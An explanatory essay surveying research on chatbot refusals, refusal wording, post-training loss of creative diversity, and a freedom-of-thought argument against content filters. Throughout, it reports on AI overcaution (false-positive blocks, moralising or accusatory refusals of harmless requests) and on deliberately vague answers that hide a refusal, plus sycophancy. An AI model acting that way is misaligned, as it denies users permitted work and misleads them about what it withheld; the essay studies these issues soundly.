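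The company does not give a false positive rate there, but its billing rules give some indication of where the rate is lowest. To discourage organised attacks on the safeguards, it charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. It charges only for biology, distillation and frontier AI development, where it says false positives were lowest as of September. A student whose harmless question is blocked in one of these categories may therefore pay for the refusal. Those low rates also leave out the dual-use work that Anthropic blocks on purpose.

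Cybersecurity is not on that list, which suggests that it has become the area with the most mistakes. Fable can help with routine security tasks, but Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates on them. Security professionals who defend computer systems can apply for verification. Everyone else will often get their answer from Opus 4.8, an older model.

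## How people react to different kinds of refusal

Companies have tried several replacements for the flat refusal, including ChatGPT's safe completions and Claude's fallback to an older model. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the form of a refusal matters to users. In the study, 480 Americans each reacted to eight chatbot replies, and they much preferred a vague answer to an open refusal.

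### Five replies to one question

Each participant used four mock chatbots, which covered dangerous subjects, offensive language, false information and privacy. The software supplied a question to ask and a motive for asking it. The questions all sounded neutral, so only the motive could make one harmful. Every participant played both innocent and malicious users. One question was how best to recover deleted messages from a phone. The innocent user was helping a relative recover family photos and messages, while the malicious user wanted to expose someone else's private conversations.

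The participant then read a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance using one of five strategies. The table illustrates each strategy, as the researchers defined it, with an invented reply to the phone question.

| Strategy | What the chatbot does | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without a reason | "I can't help with that." |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | "I can't help with that, because the messages might belong to someone else." |
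| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | "I can't help recover messages, but I can explain how to back up a phone." |
| Partial compliance | Answers in general terms | "It's sometimes possible, depending on the phone, its backups and how much time has passed." |
| Full compliance | Answers completely | "Look in the 'Recently Deleted' folder first. If they aren't there, restore a backup from before the deletion." |

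In this version of partial compliance, the chatbot must not say it is leaving anything out, which creates what the researchers call an "illusion of compliance". GPT-5's fireworks reply, discussed in an earlier section, was more open because it declined to give the numbers.

Participants rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several scales. These averages follow from the researchers' regression results.

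| Strategy | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Zheng and colleagues say that partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a direct refusal. This refers to the increase over a full answer. A direct refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points over a full answer, while partial compliance raised it by 1.11, which is 61% less. The overall frustration score was about a third lower with partial compliance, at 3.41 instead of 5.15. The difference is large by either measure, and giving a reason or offering a related subject helped much less.

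#### Motives made little difference

The response strategy explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found a reply, while the user's motive explained 0.04%. Participants playing a snoop objected to a refusal about as much as those playing a helpful relative.

The paper also claims that malicious users reacted worse to refusals than innocent ones, but this seems to be a misreading of the regression, which has a separate term for whether the reply suited the user's motive. A refusal always suited a malicious user and never suited an innocent one, so the terms have to be added together. Compared with an innocent user who got a full answer, satisfaction after a direct refusal was 3.9 points lower for innocent users and 3.3 points lower for malicious ones, so direct refusals bothered innocent users slightly more. After partial compliance, satisfaction was 1.6 points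 lower for both groups.

Malicious users were nearly as satisfied with a full answer as innocent users were. A company that judged its safeguards only by user satisfaction would end up removing them.

#### Why the ratings may flatter vague answers

Participants rated partial compliance and explained refusal about equally transparent, although the chatbot said it was withholding something only in the explained refusal. They judged each reply right after reading it and never had to act on it. Someone who needed to recover the messages would soon notice that "depending on the phone" was no help, and might then be more annoyed than by an open refusal. A novelist who asks for a fight scene and gets a vague one has the same problem.

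The questions were also much milder than most that real chatbots refuse. One asked about the benefits of a balanced diet, and a refusal to answer it would probably baffle people. None of the 20 questions asked the chatbot to write a story. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check whether people stayed in their assigned roles, and that a single reply differs from a long conversation.

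#### What models did, and what their training rewarded

The researchers also tested nine models on the study's 45 questions and 440 harsher-sounding ones from another test. The models used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. OpenAI's GPT-4 models gave the most direct refusals, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to use redirection.

One reason may be training, in which a reward model scores answers so that the chatbot learns to write the kind that scores well. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models, plus GPT-4o acting as a judge, and partial compliance often ranked last among the refusals. When the user's motive was malicious, several of the six judges ranked direct refusal first. OpenAI's safe-completion training has since explicitly rewarded general answers. But the older reward models' low rankings of partial compliance may have been partly justified, since an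 answer that is deliberately vague without telling the user so is poor by most standards.

### Repeated refusals and real conversations

Explanations seem to help less when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each of 599 Americans 18 ready-made answers to factual questions, some correct and some false. Four of the five groups also saw either two or four refusals, which were due to uncertainty rather than safety.

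When there were two refusals, adding a short reason, such as conflicting information, raised average satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When there were four, it raised the average only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasons were only a few words long, and more specific ones might have kept helping as refusals increased. Still, the result suggests that a brief explanation will do little to satisfy a biologist who hits a filter every day.

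Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. This is another reason to distrust satisfaction as a measure of quality, since people seem to favor anything that looks like an answer.

In both experiments the researchers chose the questions, so participants lost nothing from a refusal. People who are refused halfway through their own work lose time and may have to find another tool. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used logs of real conversations with 15 models to measure what such people did next.

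The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, partly by chance. Kireyev treated this variation as a natural experiment. He compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the content of the prompts and how risky a moderation system judged them.

Kireyev had enough data for precise estimates in 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal made users 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to continue. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect.

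For GPT-3.5, the estimate was in the opposite direction, though with a wide margin of error. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request. A second message can therefore mean the user is annoyed, and silence after a good answer can mean the user has what they needed. The figures measure how often people gave up on the conversation, which is only part of the harm a refusal does. The study also treats all refusals alike, so it doesn't show whether gentler ones would have kept more people talking.

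Refusals on ethical grounds also do poorly in votes by real users. Kireyev cites Pasch's analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. These refusals won 8% of their comparisons, while ordinary answers won 36%.

### How wording assigns blame

The reason a chatbot gives for refusing also implies who is at fault. If it tells the relative with the phone that it doesn't know how to recover messages, it implies that the fault is its own. Citing its guidelines implies that the company is at fault, and saying that it's wrong to read other people's private messages implies that the relative is snooping.

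Li and colleagues tested 16 models with harmful prompts. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited rules and 1% claimed the model was unable to comply. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologised in more than 90% of their refusals in early 2024, but in at most 4% by early 2026. About 55% of refusals offered help with something else, and 39% actually provided some.

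An accusation may be fair when the request is harmful, as these requests were. But an innocent user may get the same accusation after a false positive, which is when an apology would help most.

A refusal that expresses concern can also imply blame. When a prompt asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. That is reasonable advice for someone who intends harm, but a thriller writer would see that they were being treated as potentially dangerous. One of the comedians in the 2023 workshops had a similar experience when a chatbot responded as if they might be suicidal. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude towards suicide and self-harm, yet around 40% of refusals on these topics described the request or its intent as wrong.

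#### Refusals in conversations about mental health

Li and colleagues analysed the wording but didn't test how people felt about it. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from people who use chatbots for mental health support. The researchers surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

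One user called the first refusal awful and said "I felt shame". Another was chatting about how alcohol affected them more as they got older, and the chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice and told them to see a doctor. The user found this infantilising and began to wonder what the company would do with the conversation. A third asked about ritual uses of a prayer and got a message that the chatbot couldn't break curses.

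The interviews complicate the case for partial compliance. Users distinguished hard refusals, which openly decline, from soft ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere while seeming to continue it. The user who had felt shame still preferred hard refusals, because they were easy to recognise and showed that something had triggered the system. This user said soft refusals might feel gentler to a newcomer but were "camouflaged" for regular users. Changing the subject isn't quite the same as giving a vague answer, but both hide the refusal. Zheng's participants saw one reply of each kind, so they had little chance to learn the pattern as daily chatbot users do.

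Users preferred refusals that attributed the limit to the system. One praised Replika for saying "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic". This is kinder than an accusation, but it misleads users if the model could discuss the topic but its maker has forbidden it. Asking what the person meant seems better. Several of the misread conversations could have continued after one question, and professionals said they ask questions too. One said they check whether a client has a plan, the means and an intention to act before deciding how worried to be.

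Professionals mostly supported sending people in danger to human help, despite the risk that giving only a crisis number would feel like the chatbot "hanging up on them". One user was angry and sad when ChatGPT told them to seek help, but later thought it had done the right thing. People in the survey likewise rated the long-term effects of refusals more favourably than the immediate ones, at 4.07 against 3.49 on a seven-point scale. The experiments collected ratings seconds after a refusal, so they would miss this change of mind.

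Only 13 of the surveyed users had been refused while seeking support. The scenarios that people rated came mostly from news reports and Reddit, where bad experiences are more likely to appear. The study is good evidence of how a refusal can hurt someone in distress, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Refusals meant to help writers

Some researchers think a chatbot should sometimes refuse harmless requests so that writers do more of their own thinking. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried this with 22 creative writers aged 20 to 33, who had between six months and 23 years of experience. Each writer brought three requests from their own unfinished work, one each for planning, drafting and revising.

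GPT-4o first handled the requests normally. The researchers then instructed it to refuse each one in six styles, such as humorous, inspirational and harshly critical. In one humorous refusal, it compared the request to "asking a toaster to DJ a wedding". Across the styles, GPT-4o said that the task was inappropriate for AI and that AI lacked the human experience to do it. It also suggested three other activities, such as visiting a café for inspiration.

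The writers found refusals most useful when they were relying on the chatbot for something they could better find elsewhere. One had planned to lightly edit the AI's output, but after a refusal decided to look for real people's experiences to make the story more realistic. Another had wanted new ideas from it and went back to the ones they already had. A third, writing about a real religion, had asked for feedback and began to doubt whether the AI could judge how readers would react.

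At other times the refusals got in the way. One writer said people whose ideas were still unclear might "give up easier". Another already knew what they wanted and said a refusal would only spoil their enjoyment. Writers also expected the chatbot to check grammar and look up facts, because they saw these as technical jobs and thought they would gain little from doing them by hand.

The writers disagreed about almost everything else. One wanted refusals only during planning, and another wanted them for any creative task. Some liked the chatbot to ask about their motive first, but one said they might not have a motive they could put into words. Harsh criticism struck some as too personal and made others want to prove the chatbot wrong. A single policy would annoy many of them, so the obvious solution is to let each writer switch refusals on or off.

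Users can't turn off safety refusals, and the reason given is a judgment of the request, as it was for the comedians who asked for offensive jokes. A writer told that an outline would be better if they wrote it themselves may disagree, but hasn't been accused of anything.

Qin and colleagues probably overstate how useful refusals would be in practice. The writers knew that the refusals were coming and had already seen the chatbot's normal answers, so they lost nothing when it refused. The writers also described what they would do next, but the researchers did not check whether they did it. One of the chatbot's reasons for refusing was also doubtful, because it said it could not do work it had just done.

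#### Asking questions instead of writing

Kang (2026), in *Stop Writing for Me*, reports a longer test with people doing their own work. Actors often keep a journal in their character's voice to understand the role, but many give up because they are too tired to start after rehearsal. Kang's tool, Actor's Note, reads the script and asks three questions a day, but never writes the journal for them. As rehearsals progress, the questions move from the character's past to the flow of emotion through the play.

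In a 14-day study, 29 professional and student actors wrote with the tool for one period and without it for another, some using the tool first and others second. When they wrote with the tool's questions, they reported less mental effort, more motivation and more confidence in their acting. Their entries also had a wider vocabulary and more words for emotions. When asked afterwards how much they still recalled the tool's style of questioning or asked themselves similar questions, they gave a rating of 4.87 out of 7. Kang calls this a high tendency, though it is less than a point above the middle of the scale.

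Actors who had Actor's Note first found that it helped them get started. One of Qin's writers feared that refusals would make people give up at that same stage. The experiences probably differed because Actor's Note immediately gave the actors something to respond to, while the writers got a lecture and a list of activities.

Kang credits the benefits to "generative refusal", the decision to withhold text. But the study compared asking actors questions with giving them no help, so it shows only that good questions help. Testing whether withholding text matters would require giving half the actors a tool that asks the same questions and also writes the entry on request.

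## Whether filters and safety training narrow brainstorming

Writers who complain that safeguards make chatbots unimaginative could be describing any of three problems. Suppose a novelist asks for ideas for a thriller set in a hospital. A filter may block the model's answer because it includes a nurse who poisons patients. Or training may have made the model favor heroic doctors so strongly that it almost never suggests the nurse, even without a filter. Or the novelist may remember earlier refusals and ask for something gentler.

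Each possibility requires different evidence. Researchers can measure blocked ideas by running the same requests with a filter on and off. They have to sample a model many times before and after training to find ideas it has stopped proposing, because one answer can't show what is missing. They would have to follow users' requests over time to find ideas that users have stopped asking for, ideally after refusing some users at random. Almost all the published experiments are about training.

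### How to measure variety

The simplest way to measure the variety of a model's answers is to ask it the same question repeatedly and count the distinct ones. This requires a rule for when two answers are the same. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so the same plot with new character names doesn't count as a different answer.

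Another method measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. Researchers then average the distance between every pair of embeddings.

Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread over the ideas. If pᵢ is the share of answers that use idea i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

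and 2^H is the effective number of ideas, meaning the number of equally common ideas that would give the same entropy.

In an invented example, a writer asks two models ten times each for a ghost story premise. Model A produces seven premises about a lighthouse keeper and one each about a haunted phone, a drowned village and a cursed piano. Model B produces three about the lighthouse keeper, three about the phone, two about the village and two about the piano. Two premises are 0.1 apart if they share an idea and 0.3 apart if they don't.

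| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas | 4 | 4 |
| Effective number of ideas | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Average distance | 0.21 | 0.26 |

If ten writers each ask model A once, about seven of them will get the lighthouse premise, even though the models are equally varied by the simple count. The average distances are close together because all the premises are short ghost stories, so even the different ones are fairly similar. None of the measures assess the quality of the ideas, and a list of random words would score very well on distance.

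### The same model before and after training

A base model has learned only to continue text. Companies then train it to follow instructions, give answers that people like and refuse harmful requests. Researchers often call all of this training "alignment", so a finding that alignment reduces variety does not by itself show that safety training does.

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024), an early and much-quoted experiment, compared a small base version of Meta's Llama 2 with its chat version. Each model generated 100 fictional customers and their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The base model's customers ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70 and covered all 16 types in a popular personality test. The chat model's customers were all between 28 and 35, and nearly all were women. They had only six of the personality types, and almost all of their reviews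 were very positive.

Mohammadi also measured the entropy of the models' choice of each next word or word fragment among the five most likely options. The average was 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model, out of a possible 2.32. Mohammadi calls this "the price of debiasing" in the paper's subtitle, but the experiment can't show that debiasing caused the drop, because Llama 2's training rewarded helpfulness as well as safety.

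Mohammadi's explanation doesn't depend on safety. In a simplified training run, a model suggests two names for a chatbot, "Jeepiti" and "Chats and Giggles", and receives a reward of 1.0 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Both names start out equally likely. After four updates, the model chooses "Jeepiti" 93% of the time, even though the other name is harmless and moderately popular. Real training includes measures that weaken this effect.

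*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base Llama 3.1 model with four further-trained versions. When asked for a random number from 0 to 10, the trained versions strongly favoured 7, while the base model chose much more evenly. In a game of hide-and-seek against an opponent that knew the model's probabilities, the larger base model escaped 75.5% of the time and Meta's own chat version 31%. Picking at random would have escaped about 85% of the time. Safety policies don't call for picking 7, so the loss of randomness probably has little to do with forbidden content.

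They also held poetry contests on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, in which people compared pairs of four-line poems by the base model and two trained versions. The base model wrote the most original poem on every subject but never the most pleasant one. Readers' overall preferences rose with pleasantness (a correlation of 0.34) and had almost no relation to originality (−0.08). If companies train models on preferences like these, they will get pleasant poems. The contests were small, though, with four subjects and five poems per model, and the base model won one of the four on overall preference.

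#### Where the variety goes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the most detailed account of when models lose variety. The researchers used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. They collected 16 answers to every prompt across 15 tasks and measured the average distance in meaning between the answers. The table shows how much each stage changed that distance, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

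| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | n/a | n/a | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning model lost most of its variety when it learned from example answers written by only two other models. The chat model started from this narrowed copy and regained some variety when it learned from a wider set of sources, but lost much of it again when it learned which answers people or other models preferred. Both models ended with about the same amount of variety.

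For stories, the effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in both finished models. But the reasoning model's score for vocabulary variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Someone who reads only one story may therefore notice the richer prose but not that other users are getting much the same plot.

An AI judge also preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all the variety in their stories, but the judge preferred those stories to the base model's only half the time.

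Further training may not make models less creative. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that every kind of further training it tested increased the variety of usable answers. A base model can produce a huge range of stories partly because many of them are bad. It may also be possible to reduce any tradeoff between training and creativity. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) trains finished models to switch back to the base model's looser style where it helps, and people rated the resulting stories more creative than those of ordinary trained models in 70.3% of comparisons.

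### Different models, similar answers

Switching chatbots may help a bored novelist less than expected. Zhang and colleagues gave 20 models 1,100 prompts and collected ten answers to each. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers per prompt and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. The small Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74, but it scored lower than GPT-4o when the researchers also counted quality.

One prompt asked for a name for a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains. In five published answers, GPT-4o suggested "Silver Mist" or "Silvermist" three times. Eight of the researchers also answered, and each gave a different name, including Oolong and Greg. They all worked or studied at the same university, so a more mixed group would probably have varied even more.

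Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the same problem across companies. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the models wrote metaphors about time, the answers seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

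Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, which is about 0.1. But two answers to the same question share a subject, length and tone even when their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. The ghost stories have the same problem, since the two models' average similarities would be 0.79 and 0.74.

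The critics also found repetitive answers when they tested 15 recent models, with 80.5% comparing time to a river. In answers supplied by the original researchers, the share was 90.2%, and only 3.3% mentioned weavers. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects the critics tested, and people have compared it to a river since ancient Greece. Without human answers, nobody can tell whether the models' answers are less imaginative than people's or just reflect a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing, but suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

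For fiction, at least, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares models with people. The study used 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, four human stories for each prompt, and stories that ten models wrote from the same prompts. Judges read one story and decided which of two others had a more similar narrative. When the first story was by a model and the other two were by a different model and a person, human judges picked the model's story 91% of the time.

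The researchers then used software to judge many more stories. When the first story was by a person, another person's story won only 30.8% of its comparisons. For most of the larger models, another story by the same model won 80% to 90%. This is the best evidence that the sameness is real. It compares one model with many writers, which is the right comparison for anyone worried about the range of stories readers will see, because millions of people use the same few models.

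### Safety, preferences or sampling settings

A common suggestion is to change the sampling settings, especially temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. These settings can't explain the drop in variety after training, because the before-and-after comparisons used the same settings for both models, but changing them may still partly restore it. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that neither a higher temperature nor instructions about what to avoid made stories much more varied. But *XTC* (2026) tests a method that excludes the most likely next words, and reports that people noticed the added variety and saw no loss of fluency.

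Changing the request can help more. When Zhang and colleagues showed three leading models their own earlier answers and asked for a different one, the models roughly matched the variety of the eight people. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Models can apparently still produce many of the missing ideas, and a novelist can get some of them by asking for a different answer.

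Training on preferences explains much of the loss, and reward models may make it worse. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and found that reward models' scores matched the human ratings less well when several answers were about equally good. If a reward model still scores one of those answers higher, training will lead the chatbot to favour it, as in the "Jeepiti" example.

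Flattery may be part of the problem too. Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, trained two small models to be less sycophantic, using only 400 examples and no training in creative writing. An automated judge then preferred the changed model's creative writing to the original's 88% of the time for Llama and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen. On a separate test of how unrelated a model's chosen words are, Llama's score rose only from 81.6 to 82.5. The result concerns the writing's judged quality more than its variety. It still suggests that a habit of pleasing the user can make writing worse even when no safety rule is involved.

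The evidence against safety training itself is weaker. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) discusses a test in which models played characters at four moral levels, from virtuous to villainous. The models played characters less faithfully as the characters became more villainous. The researchers who ran the test mainly blamed safety training, which is plausible because a convincing villain has to lie and threaten people. The paper offers another explanation, that stories with kind and cooperative characters are more common in the human writing that models learn from.

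*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) makes the related point that many of the subjects companies train models to refuse are central to novels. But safety rules don't seem to account for all of the models' moralising. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a study of writing with AI, found that the model moralised less on sensitive topics than on harmless ones.

The most likely explanation is that training in general makes models repetitive, and safety training adds a smaller loss concentrated in dark fiction. The before-and-after comparisons can't confirm this because none of them separates safety examples from the rest of the training. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of one base model on the same data, except that one copy would get ordinary helpful answers in place of the refusals. If that copy wrote more convincing murderers but still named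 every horse Silver Mist, the repetition would be due to general training.

### When people use the ideas

Experiments suggest that a repetitive model often makes its users more repetitive, even though they can reject its suggestions. Karouzos and colleagues cite one experiment in which writing with a model made people's texts less varied, and another in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced less distinct ideas.

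AI can improve individual work while reducing variety across a group. Jiang and colleagues cite Doshi and Hauser (2024), whose title, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, gives the result. For example, if ten struggling writers all receive the same good premise, each story may improve while the collection gets duller.

Constraints can also help. Excluding the most likely words and asking for a different answer both work by ruling out obvious ideas. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, deliberate refusals prompted some writers to look elsewhere for ideas, and a safety filter could do the same by accident. But a filter blocks ideas because of their subject, whether or not they are obvious. In the hospital thriller, it would remove the poisoning nurse and leave the heroic doctors.

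### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared how people brainstorm with the same model when its filter is on and when it is off. Nor does anyone seem to have tested whether refusals make people censor their later requests. Kireyev found that refusals made users of some models more likely to abandon a conversation, but someone who leaves may ask another chatbot the same question. Zheng and colleagues recorded how people felt about different refusals, but not what they asked for afterwards.

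The experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could recruit 600 fiction writers and give them all the same open model with the same settings. A filter like those on commercial chatbots would check every request and answer for a randomly chosen half of the writers. Both groups would keep a narrow filter for the most severe harms, so nobody would get help with a real weapon. Each writer would develop ideas for a crime novel and a comedy about a family holiday.

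The researchers would count the distinct ideas in the writers' requests, the model's answers and the final lists. If the filter narrows brainstorming, the filtered group should end up with a smaller range of crime plots than the other group, but about the same range of holiday plots. Readers who didn't know which group each writer was in would rate the results to show whether the lost ideas were worth having.

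To test for self-censorship, the researchers could bring all the writers back a week later and switch off the broad filter, telling them only at the end. Each writer's first request would be the most informative, because the writers would not yet have discovered the change. If writers from the filtered group asked for milder crimes than the others did, they had probably learned from the earlier refusals to hold back.

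The main difficulty is that refusals may be rare. At Claude Fable 5.1's rate of 0.34% on harmless but sensitive prompts, a writer who sends 20 requests has about a 7% chance of being refused at least once, so only about 20 of the 300 writers in the filtered group would see a refusal. The researchers would need many more writers, or topics that set off filters much more often, as some puzzle prompts did for game designers. In everyday brainstorming, training probably narrows the range of ideas more than blocking does, because it affects every answer.

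## The argument that filters restrict freedom of thought

Even if filters remove few ideas from everyday brainstorming, a writer may object to a company removing any. In July 2025 the policy consultant Caroline De Cock argued in Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought* that chatbot filters restrict thought as well as speech. Her argument has four steps:

1. People often use chatbots in private to try out ideas, much as they write in a notebook or talk to a friend.
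2. Trying out ideas in this way is part of thinking.
3. Companies close off some subjects with vague policies, often because they fear bad publicity or lawsuits and not because the answer would be illegal or harmful.
4. Filters therefore limit people's freedom to think, and can even shape which ideas seem "thinkable".

De Cock proposes that companies filter private conversations less than public posts, which she accepts may need stricter moderation. She suggests that chatbots in private conversations answer controversial requests with context, balanced viewpoints or encouragement to think critically, instead of refusing.

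Most commenters disliked the essay. One dismissed the author's biography as a euphemism for lobbying. The biography, which also appears in *Caroline De Cock's Techdirt Profile*, mentions "policy advocacy". Her job doesn't make the argument wrong, but other readers objected to the argument itself.

### Thought and expression in human rights law

Freedom of thought is a specific legal right, protected by Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty. *Think Again* (2025), a brief from ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, explains that states may never limit this right, even in a national emergency. They may limit freedom of expression by law where necessary to protect, for example, national security, public health or other people's rights.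 The UN committee that interprets the treaty has written that Article 18 "does not permit any limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought.

International law doesn't define "thought", and courts have rarely applied the right. The UN's first detailed attempt to describe it came from Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, a report by the organisation's expert on freedom of religion or belief. Ahmed Shaheed proposed that the right has four attributes:

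- People don't have to reveal their thoughts.
- Nobody may punish them for their thoughts, whether real or inferred.
- Nobody may alter their thoughts by impermissible means.
- States should create an environment in which people can think freely.

A refusal doesn't force anyone to reveal a thought or punish anyone for having one. Latitude came closer to doing both in 2021, when its staff read players' private stories and its filter banned some of those players. For ordinary filters, the dispute is about the other two attributes.

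The line between thought and expression isn't sharp. Shaheed quotes Canada's Supreme Court, which observed that many thoughts take shape only when people express them. This supports De Cock's claim that trying out ideas is part of thinking. But Shaheed also warns that giving expressions of thought absolute protection may stretch the right too far. De Cock doesn't ask for this, but if a conversation with a chatbot legally counted as thought, a government could never stop the chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, however dangerous to other people, because the right is absolute.

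### Is a chatbot part of the mind?

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) offers the best philosophical support for treating a tool as part of thinking. One of its examples is the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but about 300 on the screen, including the time to choose the button, so players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that turning the shape on the screen is part of the player's thinking, because a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head also counts when it happens outside.

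They extend this from processes to beliefs with Otto, an invented man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. Otto looks up a museum's address in his notebook just as other people recall it from memory, so Clark and Chalmers hold that he believed the museum was there even before he looked. They count the notebook's entries as beliefs because Otto relies on it constantly, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary. They add that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as morally significant as interfering with the person.

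In 1998, Clark and Chalmers doubted that the internet would count as part of the mind for most people. McCarthy-Jones (2019), in *The Autonomous Mind*, argues that smartphones have changed this, because much of the population now always has a search engine at hand, consults it when a question comes up, and trusts the sources it finds. The paper concludes that "Internet searches have become thought", and that the absolute right to freedom of thought should cover them along with diaries. McCarthy-Jones's later essay *The state can read your mind* includes conversations on AI platforms among the places where people think.

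The later essay is about governments reading what people type, as when Britain's technology secretary had to hand over conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Keeping officials away from a user's questions does not guarantee the user an answer. A court could treat the questions as the user's thoughts and the replies as the company's product, which would keep the police from reading a novelist's questions but still let the company refuse to answer them.

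Chatbots also fit Otto's case poorly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that people shouldn't trust a chatbot's answers without checking them, so a well-used chatbot is "consulted, not extended". This is a good reason not to count its answers as the user's beliefs, but a weaker objection to De Cock, because brainstorming is a process and not a belief. Clark and Chalmers mention people brainstorming around a table as a likely example of extended thinking, and nobody at the table has to accept every suggestion.

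Availability is a bigger problem for the argument. Clark and Chalmers concede that if Otto's notebook were often missing when he needed it, its contents might not count as his beliefs. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that has always refused to discuss poisons was never part of a novelist's thinking about them, so a refusal takes nothing away from the novelist's mind. The extended mind thesis supports people who lose a tool they already rely on much more strongly. When Google began erasing flagged scenes in AI Studio, the writers who worked there every day were more like Otto would be if someone tore pages out of his notebook.

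Some people also depend on chatbots more than others. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue that designers increasingly favour short, practical exchanges over long exploratory ones, and that this disadvantages neurodivergent people and others who think or relate differently. For some of these users, they write, the choice is between a chatbot and silence. They are criticising efforts to stop people from treating AI as human, not content filters, but their argument gives reason to doubt that everyone who meets a refusal can think in some other way.

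### A notebook, a friend or a company

De Cock compares a chatbot to both a notebook and a friend, but neither comparison shows that people have a right to a chatbot that contributes ideas and never refuses, which her argument depends on. A notebook accepts anything its owner writes but contributes no ideas, while a friend contributes ideas but may decline to help with a cruel joke. Few people would think the friend's refusal violated anyone's freedom of thought. De Cock could reply that a friend refuses out of conscience, while a company may refuse to avoid bad publicity. That motive makes the company's refusal less admirable, but not an interference with the user's mind.

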